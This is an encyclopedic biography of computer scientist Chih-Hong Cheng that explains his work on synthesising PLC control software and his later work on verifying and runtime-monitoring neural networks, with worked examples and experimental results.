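# Chih-Hong Cheng: from synthesising control software to assuring learned systems

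## Education, career and the synthesis of control software, 2008 to 2016

Chih-Hong Cheng is a computer scientist who works on the safety of software that controls machines. He is professor of Safety and Explainability of Learning Systems at the University of Oldenburg in Germany. Until 2016 he mainly built tools that generate control programs from logical specifications, and in about 2017 he turned to the safety of neural networks.

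Cheng received a master's degree in electrical engineering from National Taiwan University in 2008 and a doctorate in computer science from the Technical University of Munich (TU Munich) in 2012, according to the University of Oldenburg's notice of his appointment, *Chih-Hong Cheng*. He then worked mostly outside universities until he moved to Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg in 2024. His employers were fortiss, a Bavarian state research institute for software-intensive systems; the automation company ABB; the car-parts supplier DENSO; and Fraunhofer IKS, a German applied research institute.

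His published biographies give few dates for these posts. Automotive IQ's speaker profile, *Chih-Hong Cheng*, places fortiss and DENSO before Fraunhofer, and TU Munich lists him as a former junior research group leader at fortiss. He probably held that post before joining ABB, since he wrote his papers of 2012 and 2013 with fortiss staff. The University of Oldenburg's short biography of November 2025 lists the professorship and a part-time appointment at Chalmers. Where the table says "on a paper", the year comes from the affiliation under his name in a publication.

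| When | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Master's degree, electrical engineering | National Taiwan University |
| 2010 (on a paper) | Doctoral researcher | TU Munich |
| 2012 | Doctorate, computer science | TU Munich |
| Undated | Junior research group leader | fortiss |
| 2014 (on a paper) | Researcher | ABB Corporate Research, Ladenburg |
| 2016 (on a paper) | Researcher; principal scientist at an undated point | fortiss |
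| Undated, before Fraunhofer | Technical manager | DENSO |
| Undated, before Chalmers | Head of department and senior scientist, "Safety Assurance for AI" | Fraunhofer IKS |
| Undated, before Chalmers | Interim professorships | TU Munich; University of Hildesheim |
| 2024 | Associate professor | Chalmers |
| By November 2025 | Professor, with a part-time post at Chalmers | University of Oldenburg |

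### Formal methods and synthesis as a game

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying systems and proving that they meet their specifications. In verification, an engineer writes a program and a tool checks it against the specification. In synthesis, the engineer writes only the specification, and the tool constructs a program that satisfies it or reports that none exists.

Much of this work uses linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of events over time. An LTL formula describes an infinite run of a system, where each step fixes the value of every input and output. Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if–then" (→), LTL has four main temporal operators. G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, F φ means that it holds at some step, and X φ means that it holds at the next step. φ U ψ means that ψ holds at some step and φ holds at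 every step before it. The weaker φ W ψ is also true if ψ never holds and φ holds for ever.

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller that satisfies a specification whatever its environment does. The standard approach treats the problem as a game. In each round, the environment sets the inputs, then the controller sets the outputs based on the inputs so far. The controller wins if the resulting infinite run satisfies the specification. A strategy that wins against every possible input sequence gives the required controller. If no such strategy exists, the specification is unrealisable.

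Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *G4LTL-ST*, give a small example. Every request must receive a grant in the same step or the next one, and two grants must never follow each other directly:

G(req → (grant ∨ X grant)) ∧ G(grant → X ¬grant)

A controller that issues a grant at every second step, regardless of the input, satisfies both parts. If the first part instead required a grant in the same step as the request, two requests in a row would force two grants in a row, and no controller could satisfy the specification. A controller could meet either requirement alone, so the conflict is apparent only after considering which inputs the environment might send.

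### Game solving in Munich

Cheng did his doctoral work with Alois Knoll, whose group at TU Munich covered robotics and embedded systems. The main software from this work was GAVS (Game Arena Visualization and Synthesis), released in 2010, and a successor that Cheng, Knoll and colleagues (2011) presented in *GAVS+* as an open platform for research on game solving. The tool displays many of the game types that occur in verification and synthesis, and SourceForge's *GAVS+* (2016) describes its purpose as mainly research and education. Cheng also taught from this material in a laboratory course on game-solving algorithms with Michael Luttenberger in 2010–11 and a seminar on synthesis in 2011.

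The basic computation in such a solver works on a game graph. Each node belongs to one of the two players, the controller or the environment, and each edge is a permitted move. To find where the controller can force play into a set X of goal nodes, the solver adds to X every controller node with at least one edge into X, and every environment node whose edges all lead into X. It repeats this step until the set stops growing. The controller can force a win from exactly the nodes in the final set, and the edges that brought its own nodes into the set form a winning strategy.

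The 194-page TU Munich dissertation *An implementation for algorithmic game solving and its applications in system synthesis* (2012) is very likely Cheng's. It matches Cheng's doctorate in year, university and subject, but the German Digital Library's catalogue record names no author. Michael Geisinger, a colleague at fortiss and another doctoral student of Knoll's, used the GAVS+ software as the solver for a system that generates control programs for modular assembly lines. In *Game-based Synthesis for Distributed Control of Industrial Assembly Lines* (2015), Geisinger credits Cheng with introducing him to software synthesis and reports synthesis times of seconds to minutes on industrial-grade plants.

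### Tolerating a lost message

The most developed application from Cheng's doctoral years concerns fault tolerance, the ability of a system to operate correctly despite a specified set of faults. Engineers usually make a system fault-tolerant by choosing a known pattern, such as resending a message, and then adjusting its details by hand. Cheng, Harald Ruess and colleagues automated both steps in *A Game-theoretic Approach for Synthesizing Fault-Tolerant Embedded Systems* (2010). The paper was an early collaboration between Cheng and Ruess, a researcher at fortiss who later co-authored the synthesis tools of 2014 and 2016.

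Their example has two processes, A and B, which repeat a 100-millisecond cycle. In each cycle, A reads a sensor, sends the value to B over a network and outputs it, for instance to a log. B waits for the value and outputs it too, for instance to an actuator. The network may lose at most one message per cycle, and A receives no confirmation of delivery. The two outputs must still agree at the end of every cycle.

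The method leaves empty slots between the existing actions and fills them from a pool of small operations: sending a message, receiving one, changing a local variable, or doing nothing. The controller's moves are the choices of operation, and the environment's moves are message transmission and loss. This game is harder than the one above because A and B each act only on local information. Whether the controller can win such a distributed game is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. Cheng and colleagues therefore searched only for strategies in which each process chooses its move from its current position, without further memory. They proved that this restricted problem is NP-complete for games in which the controller must reach a goal, so it is still hard in the worst case but can be solved by search. The inserted operations can store information,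 so the restriction is less limiting than it may seem.

For the example, the user selected ingredients for a "fail-then-resend" scheme and left the timing open. In the solution, B checks whether the value has arrived and, if not, sends a request. A then sends the value again, and B uses it. This works because, under the fault assumption, a network that has already lost the original message cannot lose the request or the reply in the same cycle.

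A second stage turned this order of events into clock times by solving linear constraints, assuming that every action takes at most 1 millisecond and every message at most 3. In one solution, B prepares its request at 62 milliseconds and sends it at 67. A looks for it at 72, prepares the answer at 77 and sends it at 82, and B takes over the value at 87. The game search took no more than 3 seconds and the constraint solving no more than 1.

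In a second trial, the authors had reversed a condition by mistake, so that A answered only if it had *not* received a request. Their tool, GECKO, still found a solution. It moved A's extra operations to a point before B started to receive, so that A always sent the value twice. With at most one loss per cycle, at least one copy must arrive. The result satisfies the specification, though it is not what the designers intended. Like the first solution, it would fail if two losses occurred in one cycle.

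### G4LTL-ST: from formulas to factory controllers

By 2012 the Munich group had begun to apply game solving to industrial automation, as described in *Game solving for industrial automation and control* (Cheng, Geisinger and colleagues, 2012). A related tool, MGSyn, generated the high-level code that coordinates the stations of a production line, but it needed an existing library of functions for the devices inside each station. G4LTL-ST, which Cheng developed at ABB with Ruess, Stefan Stattelmann and Chung-Hao Huang (later a co-author on neural network monitoring), could generate some of those low-level functions.

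G4LTL-ST targets the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a program and sets outputs, typically in a cycle of milliseconds. Engineers program PLCs in the fairly low-level languages of the IEC 61131-3 standard, and G4LTL-ST produces code in one of them, Structured Text. Plain LTL handles only true-or-false signals, but a PLC also reads continuous measurements and runs timers. Most of the technical contribution is in supporting these measurements and timers.

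Consider two sensor values x and y between 0 and 4, and three requirements:

- G(x + y > 3 → X grant1)
- G(x² + y² < 7/2 → X grant2)
- G ¬(grant1 ∧ grant2)

G4LTL-ST first replaces the two arithmetic conditions with true-or-false inputs, req1 and req2, which discards all information about how the conditions are related. In the simplified game, the environment wins immediately by setting both inputs to true. The controller must then issue both grants at the next step, which the third requirement forbids, so the specification appears unrealisable.

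The tool then passes the offending combination to a separate arithmetic solver, which checks whether any real values of x and y could produce it. No values can, because if x + y exceeds 3, then x² + y² is at least (x + y)²/2 and so exceeds 4.5, which is above 7/2. G4LTL-ST therefore adds the assumption G ¬(req1 ∧ req2) and solves the game again, this time successfully. If the combination had been possible, the tool would have reported the specification as unrealisable. The loop may run many times in larger problems, but it checks only combinations that affect the outcome of the game.

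G4LTL-ST treats timers similarly. At a cycle time of 50 milliseconds, a requirement that a warning light stay on for 10 seconds would need up to 200 nested "next" operators. G4LTL-ST instead introduces one signal that starts a timer and another that indicates its expiry, and initially assumes only that the timer will expire at some point after it starts. The PLC's own timer supplies the exact duration when the program runs.

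The code generated for this example includes a branch for the case in which both arithmetic conditions hold. In that branch, the program enters a state it never leaves, with grant1 permanently on. The specification allows this because it has the form "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds", which requires nothing once the assumption fails. Arithmetic rules out that case here, but it can't rule out the failure of an assumption about a physical plant.

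G4LTL-ST can also propose assumptions of its own. When a specification is unrealisable, the tool takes a longest path along which the environment defeats the controller, generalises it with a template, and assumes that the pattern does not occur. For example, if the environment wins by sending a signal *a* once and then never again, the tool proposes the assumption that *a* keeps recurring (G F *a*). In the manufacturing cases, the specification often lacked limits on how quickly workpieces arrive. Cheng and colleagues argued that such a suggestion is more useful to an engineer than a description of the environment's winning strategy. Somebody must still decide whether the real plant behaves as assumed. The assumption may also be unnecessary, because the tool explores the game only to a fixed depth (3 in the experiments), and some specifications that failed at that depth have a controller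 at a greater depth.

The paper reports synthesis results for 11 test cases, some from public sources and some from ABB projects. Synthesis took 0.075 to 21 seconds, with nine cases finishing in under 4 seconds, and produced 41 to 1,374 lines of code. The slowest case was a safety function that uses four sensors to let workpieces into a danger zone without stopping the machine. Its 13 lines of specification produced the 1,374 lines of code. The paper says hand-written PLC blocks usually have up to 1,000 lines, so the cases are realistic in size, though it also calls them simple. It describes the tool as a practical alternative to low-level programming and recommends extensive field tests of the assumption generator. The timings support the claim that synthesis is fast enough for blocks with few inputs and outputs, but they do not show whether plant engineers can write the formulas.

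### GXW: a smaller language and readable code

Back at fortiss, Cheng addressed two remaining problems with LTL synthesis, its long running time and the opacity of its output. Synthesis for full LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that its worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the specification. The output is typically one large state machine or logic circuit, in which an engineer can hardly tell which part implements which requirement. Standards for safety-related software, such as IEC 61508 for industry, DO-178C for aviation and ISO 26262 for cars, require this link between parts and requirements, known as traceability.

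In *Structural Synthesis for GXW Specifications*, Cheng, Hamza and Ruess (2016) responded by restricting the language to GXW, a fragment of LTL that admits six patterns, all built from "always", "next" and "weak until". They arrived at GXW by studying PLC training material and expressed more than 70 control scenarios in it.

An automatic sliding door shows how it works. The inputs report a person in the sensing field, doors fully closed, doors fully open, and expiry of a timer. The outputs drive an opening motor and a closing motor and start the timer. Seven requirements, S1 to S7, describe the behaviour:

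- S1: when somebody enters the field, the opening motor runs until the door is fully open.
- S2: when the timer expires, the closing motor runs until the doors touch, somebody is in the field, or the opening motor is on.
- S3: the opening motor stays off until somebody first enters.
- S4: the opening motor is off whenever the door is fully open.
- S5: the timer starts exactly when the door reaches its open limit.
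- S6: the closing motor is off whenever somebody is in the field.
- S7: the two motors never run together.

The algorithm builds a small component for each of S1 to S4 and S6, according to its pattern, rather than searching for one machine that satisfies all seven requirements. It also adds monitors that detect events such as "somebody has just entered", and connects the parts. S5 becomes a monitor connected directly to the timer output. Each component is labelled with the number of its requirement, so an engineer can tell why any part of the controller is there.

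Several requirements may govern the same output. For example, S1, S3 and S4 all concern the opening motor. At any moment, each of their components sends "on", sends "off" or leaves the value unspecified, and another component combines the results. If all three leave it unspecified, the motor takes a default value, which the algorithm determines with a logic solver. S7 forces this default to be "off". The solver also checks that no two components can ever send opposite values at the same time.

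The complexity is lower because, if a GXW specification is unrealisable, the environment can always force a violation within a bounded number of steps. The bound is roughly the number of requirements plus the total number of "next" steps in their trigger conditions. An algorithm therefore never has to consider longer runs, which puts the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. However, GXW is less expressive because it has no "eventually". S1, for example, requires the motor to run until the door is open but does not require the door ever to open. The component-based algorithm is also incomplete. It rejects some realisable specifications because their components would depend on each other in a circle, although this did not happen in any of the test cases.

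Cheng and colleagues compared their tool, GXW, with Acacia+, a synthesis tool for full LTL, on 19 of the scenarios. The two performed similarly on small problems, and Acacia+ was faster on six, including the sliding door (0.18 seconds against 0.39). Starting the Java software took about a quarter of a second of every GXW run. GXW was much faster on problems with more signals. A conveyor with 12 inputs and 5 outputs took 0.89 seconds with GXW and 51.6 with Acacia+. On the two largest problems, with 13 inputs and 13 outputs and with 22 inputs and 16 outputs, Acacia+ reached the 600-second time limit, while GXW needed 1.2 and 0.8 seconds. The comparison slightly favours GXW because the team did not add the manual annotations that let Acacia+ split a specification into parts, but this probably does not explain such large differences.

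Even with fast synthesis, writing the specification took judgement. The last condition in S2, that closing stops if the opening motor is on, does not appear in the textual description of the door. Without it, the specification would require both motors to run at once if a timer expired while the door was opening. S7 forbids this, so the specification would be unrealisable. Cheng and colleagues remarked that finding this condition takes creativity and an engineer. They considered the lack of automated feedback one of the main obstacles to using synthesis in practice, both when no controller can satisfy a specification and when a controller satisfies it in an unintended way.

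## First proofs about neural networks at fortiss, 2017 to 2018

In 2017, Cheng and several fortiss colleagues began publishing on neural networks, which have nothing like the requirement labels in GXW's controllers. In a short biography, Cheng gives no reason for the change of direction. Georg Nührenberg, a researcher at fortiss, wrote three verification papers with Cheng and Ruess in this period. Nührenberg also co-wrote the later toolkit nn-dependability-kit, according to fortiss' publication list for Chung-Hao Huang.

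### Safety standards without readable code

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a non-linear function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. No engineer chooses the weights, and usually no single weight corresponds to a requirement, so the network lacks the traceability that safety standards expect.

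In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) started from three aims of existing certification practice and proposed a counterpart of each for neural networks. For the first aim, understandability, they proposed replacing requirement-to-code traceability with links between individual neurons and the input features that activate them.

Testing is the normal way to establish correctness, the second aim. One common measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a program can change a decision by itself. In a network whose neurons use the smooth function tan⁻¹, a single test satisfies this measure, because the neurons contain no branches. A ReLU does contain a branch, and each added ReLU doubles the number of possible branch combinations, so forty ReLUs have 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion.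 Because the measure is trivial to satisfy for tan⁻¹ networks and impractical for ReLU networks, Cheng and colleagues proposed replacing it with formal analysis against safety properties.

The third aim is validity, meaning that the specification describes the right system. For a network, the training data is part of the specification, and the knowledge in it is implicit. Engineers would therefore have to validate the data too, for instance by making sure it contains no risky driving.

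### A motion predictor for highway driving

The team tried the proposal on a network that Diehl, Knoll and others had developed to predict suitable motions for a car on a highway. The network takes 84 numbers describing the car's speed, the nearest vehicles in each direction and the road, and outputs a probability distribution over the car's sideways velocity and forward acceleration.

The safety rule in the paper's abstract is never to suggest a move to the right lane when another vehicle is on the right. The experiments check the corresponding rule for the left, which requires the mean of the predicted leftward velocity to stay below a threshold when there is a vehicle on the left. Cheng and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 10 to 60 neurons each, then computed the highest leftward velocity that any input with a vehicle on the left could produce.

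| Hidden layers | Highest leftward velocity (m/s) | Computing time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 | 5.4 |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 | 549 |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 | 28 |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 | 646 |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 | 13,351 |
| 4 × 60 | No maximum found; proved never above 3 | 11,060 |

For the largest network, the solver ran out of time before it found the maximum, but in about three hours it proved that the velocity never exceeds 3 metres per second. This guarantee is weak, because at that speed a car crosses a lane 3.5 metres wide in little more than a second. The property also concerns only the mean, so a network could satisfy it while giving some probability to a fast move to the left.

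The team checked the training data for dangerous examples and then trained all the networks on it, but some of them still violated the safety property. (The paper does not give the threshold, so readers cannot tell from the table which ones.) This is the paper's best argument for formal analysis, since clean data was evidently not enough. The evidence for the first part of the proposal is weaker. Cheng and colleagues found that techniques such as deconvolution, which shows what input patterns activate a neuron, made the networks only partly understandable.

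### How much change a classifier tolerates

The method behind these proofs came from *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017). The paper examines how much an input to a classifier, a network that assigns each input to one of several classes, can change before the classification becomes unreliable.

Such a network usually ends with a function called softmax, which turns the final values into probabilities. It raises e to each value and divides each result by the sum of the results. The values −1, 2 and 3, for example, give probabilities of about 0.013, 0.265 and 0.721.

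The paper defines a perturbation bound Φ_m for each class m. The size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to all the individual inputs, |ε₁| + |ε₂| + … + |ε_d|. Φ_m is then the largest number for which the following holds:

- Take any input for which class m is at least α times as probable as every other class.
- Change that input by a total of less than Φ_m.
- Then at most k − 1 other classes are as probable as m or more probable.

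The parameter α excludes inputs for which the network's top classes have nearly equal probabilities. Suppose an image has probability 0.35 of being a "5" and 0.34 of being a "0". With α = 1.1 the analysis ignores it, because 0.35 is less than 1.1 times 0.34. With α = 1 the analysis would include it, along with any input for which several classes tie exactly, and such ties can push the bound down to zero.

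The parameter k sets how far class m may fall in the ranking. With k = 1, m must stay in first place. All the experiments used k = 2, which only requires m to stay among the two most probable classes. A change smaller than the computed bound could therefore still put one wrong class first, so these bounds do not guarantee correct classification.

To compute Φ_m, Cheng and colleagues described the network twice in one optimisation problem, once for the original input and once for the changed input. In the first copy, class m must be at least α times as probable as any other class. In the second, k or more other classes must be at least as probable as m. The solver finds the smallest total change that meets both conditions across all permitted original inputs, so the result holds for every one of them. Softmax does not complicate the problem, because one class is α times as probable as another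 exactly when its value before softmax is larger by ln α.

### One ReLU as six inequalities

The solver handles mixed-integer programming (MIP), which is optimisation under linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU is not linear, but it consists of two linear pieces. The "big-M" method adds a variable b, which is 1 for the positive piece and 0 for the other, and a constant M at least as large as any value the neuron can reach in either direction. For a weighted sum z and an output x, the constraints are:

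- x ≥ 0 and x ≥ z
- z ≤ bM and z ≥ −(1 − b)M
- x ≤ z + (1 − b)M and x ≤ bM

Let M = 3. If z = 2, then b cannot be 0, because the third inequality would require 2 ≤ 0. With b = 1, the constraints require x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 2, so the output is 2. If z = −2, then b cannot be 1, because the fourth inequality would require −2 ≥ 0. With b = 0, the constraints require x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, so the output is 0.

The size of M affects how efficiently a MIP solver can search. The solver first lets b take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but inexact. It then splits the problem into the cases b = 0 and b = 1 where necessary, and drops any case that the inexact version already rules out. For z = −2, where the true output is 0, the inexact version allows outputs up to 0.5 with M = 3 and up to 4,999 with M = 10,000. The looser bound rules out almost nothing, so the solver has to examine many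 more cases.

Cheng and colleagues therefore calculated a separate M for each neuron by passing the input ranges through the network. If a neuron has two inputs between 0 and 1 with weights 2 and −1, its sum lies between −1 and 2, so M = 2 is enough. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the neuron needs no b. They also tightened the ranges by solving small MIP problems over two or more layers at a time, and set the solver to split on neurons in the early layers first, since these influence all the later ones.

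### Single images and whole input spaces

The paper reports two kinds of experiment that differ greatly in difficulty. In the first, the input was fixed, and the solver only had to decide whether altering it by a given amount could change its classification. Most of these checks used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, and networks with 576 inputs and 100 or 200 hidden neurons.

With M set to 10,000 throughout, 8 of the 20 MNIST checks reached the one-hour time limit. Calculating M from the input ranges reduced this to 7, and adding the two heuristics reduced it to 2. One check that had timed out under both simpler methods finished in 128 seconds. Some easy checks became much slower, including one that went from 0.3 to 152 seconds, because the preparation took longer than the original search. The reported speed-up of roughly a hundredfold therefore applies only to hard cases.

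The second kind of experiment computed Φ_m itself, over all inputs. The networks had only 27 to 60 inputs and 15 to 70 hidden neurons, and they controlled an agent in a simple game or a car in a highway simulation. For one output of the game agent, the bound rose from 0.15 at α = 1.1 to 1.27 at α = 1.7, and each calculation took less than half a second. The calculation for the network with 60 inputs took 37 minutes, with the search running 360-fold in parallel.

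Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that the method was sometimes feasible only with a high α. In one highway case α was 78, so the bound covers only inputs that the network classifies with great confidence. They computed no such bound for MNIST.

They hoped engineers would use perturbation bounds as a contract between a network and its sensors. The sensor designers would guarantee a maximum error, and the network would tolerate any error below its bound. They called the work "only a first tiny step" and listed several limits. The bound uses a single measure of change and applies to a fixed network, whereas real networks often receive further training in use. It also does not generally cover transformations such as rotation and scaling. Turning a digit slightly can alter many pixels, so the total change may far exceed the bound even though a person would still read the same digit.

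### Networks as digital circuits

In *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017), Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues verified larger networks by choosing a simpler kind. In a binarized network, every weight and signal is +1 or −1. A neuron counts how many of its inputs equal the corresponding weights and outputs +1 if at least half match. For inputs +1, +1, −1, +1, +1 and weights −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, three of the five match, so the output is +1.

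A digital circuit can do this counting, so the team could use existing hardware verification tools. These tools turn the circuit and the property into one large true-or-false formula, and a solver searches for an input that violates the property. Neurons in the same layer often share some weights, so the circuit can count the shared part once. Finding the best way to share these counts is NP-hard, so the team used a fast approximate method.

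The largest network classified traffic signs and had 2,352 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. The team checked whether any input could produce high values for two conflicting classes at once, such as a stop sign and a priority road sign. Without sharing, the solver ran out of memory. With sharing, it found such inputs in under ten minutes for all four thresholds tested. These results expose faults in the network rather than prove it safe. The largest network for which the team proved that no such input exists had three layers of 500 neurons. That proof took 31 minutes without sharing and 41 with it.

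### Reluplex and the verifiers of 2026

A group at Stanford University worked on the same problem at the same time. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into its two cases only after five repairs.

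Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. Reluplex proved that 42 of them never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. It proved a different property for 41 networks, after about 110 hours of computing in total, and timed out on the other four.

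Reluplex solved all eight of a set of simpler problems about these networks, while the general-purpose solver Gurobi solved three and timed out whenever it had to split cases. The heuristics in *Maximum Resilience* address the same weakness of general solvers, but neither team compared the two tools directly. Both teams faced a similar limit, since Katz and colleagues could prove robustness over all inputs only for small networks. They also showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so some cases will probably always be slow.

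Verifiers have since become far more powerful. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It uses a graphics processor to calculate linear bounds on each layer and splits cases where the bounds are too loose. For smaller networks it still uses a MIP formulation. Vibecheck came second, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

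The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner solved all 18 problems about it, some of which allow changes to only a few pixels. The winner also solved 38 of 60 problems in a set chosen partly because earlier attempts had timed out, and 123 of 200 problems about small vision transformers, a more complex type of image network. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but almost none of those problems have known violations, so they are a poor test of whether a reported proof is correct. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

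Most of the competition's problems concern a limited region of inputs, as the single-image checks of 2017 did. Problems that cover a whole input space, as Φ_m does, still involve few inputs. Ladner and colleagues describe one such set, which consists of 12 safety checks for control systems with two to six inputs. The winner solved all of them.

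## Runtime monitors and a safety toolkit with fortiss and DENSO, 2018 to 2020

To prove a property of a neural network, an expert must first state that property, which nobody can do for many tasks. No formula describes every image of a stop sign, for example, so no solver can check that a network recognises them all. Once a car is on the road, the system also has no correct answers to compare with the network's decisions. From 2018 Cheng also worked on runtime monitors, which are components that watch a system in operation and warn when its behaviour leaves a recorded or specified range.

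The 2018 papers on monitoring, dependability metrics and the toolkit list Cheng's affiliation as fortiss. By 2020 he was at DENSO AUTOMOTIVE Deutschland. Hirotoshi Yasuoka of DENSO Corporation had already co-written the monitoring and metrics papers and another on test coverage. A joint DENSO–fortiss project also helped fund the toolkit. It is unclear from the papers which parts were Yasuoka's.

### Recording which neurons are on

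A ReLU neuron is either on, with an output above zero, or off. Neurons close to the output tend to respond to high-level features, so the on–off pattern of such a layer is a rough record of what the network found in an image. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor from these patterns in three steps:

1. After training, feed the training images through the network again. For each image that the network classifies correctly, add the layer's pattern to a set for that class.
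2. Enlarge each set with all patterns that differ from a recorded one in at most γ positions. The number of differing positions is called the Hamming distance.
3. In operation, look up each new pattern in the set for the predicted class, and warn if it is absent.

Suppose the monitor watches four neurons, and the correctly classified training images of cars produce only the patterns 1010 and 1000. The network then misclassifies an image of a scooter as a car, and the image produces the pattern 0110. This differs from 1010 in two positions and from 1000 in three, so the monitor warns if γ is 0 or 1, but not if γ is 2.

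The set holds 2 of the 16 possible patterns at γ = 0, 8 at γ = 1 and 14 at γ = 2, so raising γ quickly makes the monitor accept almost every pattern. To choose γ, Cheng and colleagues raised it step by step on a validation set (labelled images kept out of training) and looked for a value at which warnings often coincided with misclassifications.

A real layer can have far too many patterns to list, so the monitor stores each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that tests one neuron at a time and ends in "yes" or "no". For 1010 and 1000, the diagram checks that neuron 1 is on, neuron 2 is off and neuron 4 is off. It skips neuron 3 because either value is acceptable. A lookup tests each neuron at most once, however many patterns the set contains. The set is also easy to enlarge to γ = 1. Removing the test on one neuron adds every pattern that differs only at that neuron, and the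 union of the results for all neurons is the enlarged set.

In practice, BDDs can handle only about 200 neurons. For wider layers, Cheng and colleagues monitored only the neurons with the most influence on the class, measured by the derivative of the class's output with respect to each neuron. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, this derivative is usually the weight connecting it to the output. The rest of the network can be any size, which the 2017 proofs did not allow.

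### Fewer warnings, more missed errors

The team tested the monitor on two networks. For MNIST, the monitor tracked all 40 neurons of the last hidden layer. For the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), it covered only the stop sign and tracked a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons.

| Network | γ | Images that triggered a warning | Warnings that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
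| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| GTSRB, stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| GTSRB, stop sign | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| GTSRB, stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| GTSRB, stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

Cheng and colleagues highlighted the last row for each network, where the monitor rarely warns and its warnings are fairly informative. However, the MNIST network misclassified 1.19% of the images, and the monitor with γ = 2 caught only about 16% of these errors. With γ = 0 it caught about 69%, but gave nearly thirteen times as many warnings. The stop-sign figures probably come from a small sample. They are consistent with a set of 240 images, in which case 54.54% means 6 errors among 11 warnings.

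The paper argues that such a monitor is easier to certify than a statistical detector because each warning carries a "sure guarantee" that no correctly classified training image of that class produced a pattern within distance γ. This is true, but the guarantee is only about patterns. Most of the MNIST warnings were about correct classifications, and the absence of a warning does not guarantee that a classification is correct.

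### False alarms on a race track

In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), Cheng described using a monitor outside the standard datasets, on a laboratory race track where a network computed waypoints for a vehicle from camera images. The monitor could raise too many warnings when nothing unusual had happened, and Cheng gave 1% as an example of an unacceptable rate. He attributed the false alarms to small random differences between recordings, such as slight changes in daylight. Enlarging the sets with a validation set did not eliminate the false alarms.

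The new method allows for such differences while it builds the monitor. For each training image, it lets every input value vary by up to Δ and calculates a lower and an upper bound for each monitored neuron. The same kind of interval calculation supplied the constant M in the 2017 proofs. Suppose the threshold is 0 and four neurons have the ranges 0.8 to 1.4, 0 to 0.3, 0 to 0.5, and exactly 0. The first neuron is certainly on, so the method records 1. The last is certainly off, so it records 0. The other two could be either, so it records "don't care". The result, 1––0, stands for four patterns, but the BDD can represent it by testing only the first and last neurons.

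An input within Δ of a training image then never triggers a warning. This method lets a neuron change only if a small input change might switch it, whereas the Hamming method with γ = 2 would let any two neurons change. Because the bounds are conservative, the monitor may still accept some patterns that no small input change could produce.

On the race track, the robust version cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. It detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, though Cheng gave no detection rates. At ten images per second, false alarms drop from one every 16 seconds to one every 80 on average, which is still far too many if the vehicle brakes each time. Cheng called the evaluation preliminary and noted that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever warned.

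### Tests by other groups

The first independent comparison, in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019), covered speed and memory. The paper proposed a monitor that groups the training images of each class into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of every neuron in each cluster. These ranges form a "box", and the monitor warns if a new input falls outside all the boxes for its class. Checking 10,000 MNIST images took 2 seconds with boxes on four layers and 17 seconds with Cheng's method on one. The paper also reported build times of 8 seconds for boxes and 48 seconds for Cheng's method, but the 8 seconds exclude more than two and a half minutes of clustering. On an 84-neuron layer, Cheng's method ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes. The limit of about 200 neurons is therefore only a rough guide, because the size of a BDD also depends on the patterns in it.

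In their 2023 tutorial, *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a later method by another team that addresses the memory problem. Instead of using BDDs, it stores all the patterns in an array and uses a graphics processor to compare a new pattern with every one of them at once. The tutorial also notes that Cheng, Huang and two colleagues had independently developed a box monitor at about the same time as Henzinger's group.

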